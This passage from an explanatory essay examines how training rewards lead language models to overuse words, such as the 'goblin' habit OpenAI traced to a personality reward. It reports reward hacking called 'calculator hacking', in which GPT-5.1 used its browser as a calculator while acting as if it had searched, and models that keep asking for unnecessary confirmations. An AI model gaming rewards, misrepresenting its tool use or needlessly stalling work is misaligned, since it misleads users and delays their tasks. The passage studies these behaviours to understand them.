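Human ratings are a better explanation for why models overuse certain words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a basic Llama model with a version that had also learned from human feedback, and listed the words that the second version used much more. In an experiment, people preferred texts with many of these words to texts with few. The model comparison couldn't separate the effect of ratings from that of other training, but the experiment shows that raters' preferences could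 have led the model to overuse these words.

It is still unclear why people liked these words. The researchers suggest the reason could be who the raters were or something about the task of rating. The earlier study found signs that people judged "delve" differently from the other words, perhaps because many already associated it with AI.

Positive skew isn't needed to explain this, because people were comparing texts. A model rewarded according to those choices uses the words more because they make its reply more likely to be chosen.

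### Goblins and calculators

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a rewarded mannerism. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. They became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. Replies in that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest.

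During training, a reward encouraged the model to sound nerdy and playful. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. The reward applied only to replies written with the Nerdy personality, but as the words became more common in those replies, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without it.

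OpenAI describes how such a habit can reinforce itself. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the playful answers contain goblins. Developers then use the model's answers as examples in later training, so the model trains on more mentions of goblins and writes about them more. The company found many examples containing goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

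OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model mentioned the creatures even more, although it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to discourage mentions of them.

The goblin habit only partly resembles superstitious conditioning. Mentioning goblins did raise the score of replies in the Nerdy personality, so the link to reward was real, though unintended. That reward did not apply to other replies, but the habit spread to them too. OpenAI traces the habit to the personality reward but doesn't say whether that reward was based on human ratings, so this case isn't evidence that generous raters cause mannerisms.

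Models can also pick up needless tool use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The paper calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as a form of reward hacking. That label implies that some reward favoured using the browser, but the reward need not have come from people.

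The habit was rare but hard to predict. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to earlier users' conversations and estimated from these that the habit would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns. After release, it appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000, or about one turn in 2,800. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service.

The system card for GPT-5.4 lists tests for two habits OpenAI had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking: this misuse of the calculator and asking for unnecessary confirmations. Unlike a needless calculation, which may take only a moment, a request for confirmation makes the user reply before the work can continue, so a model that keeps asking unnecessarily delays the task and lengthens the conversation.
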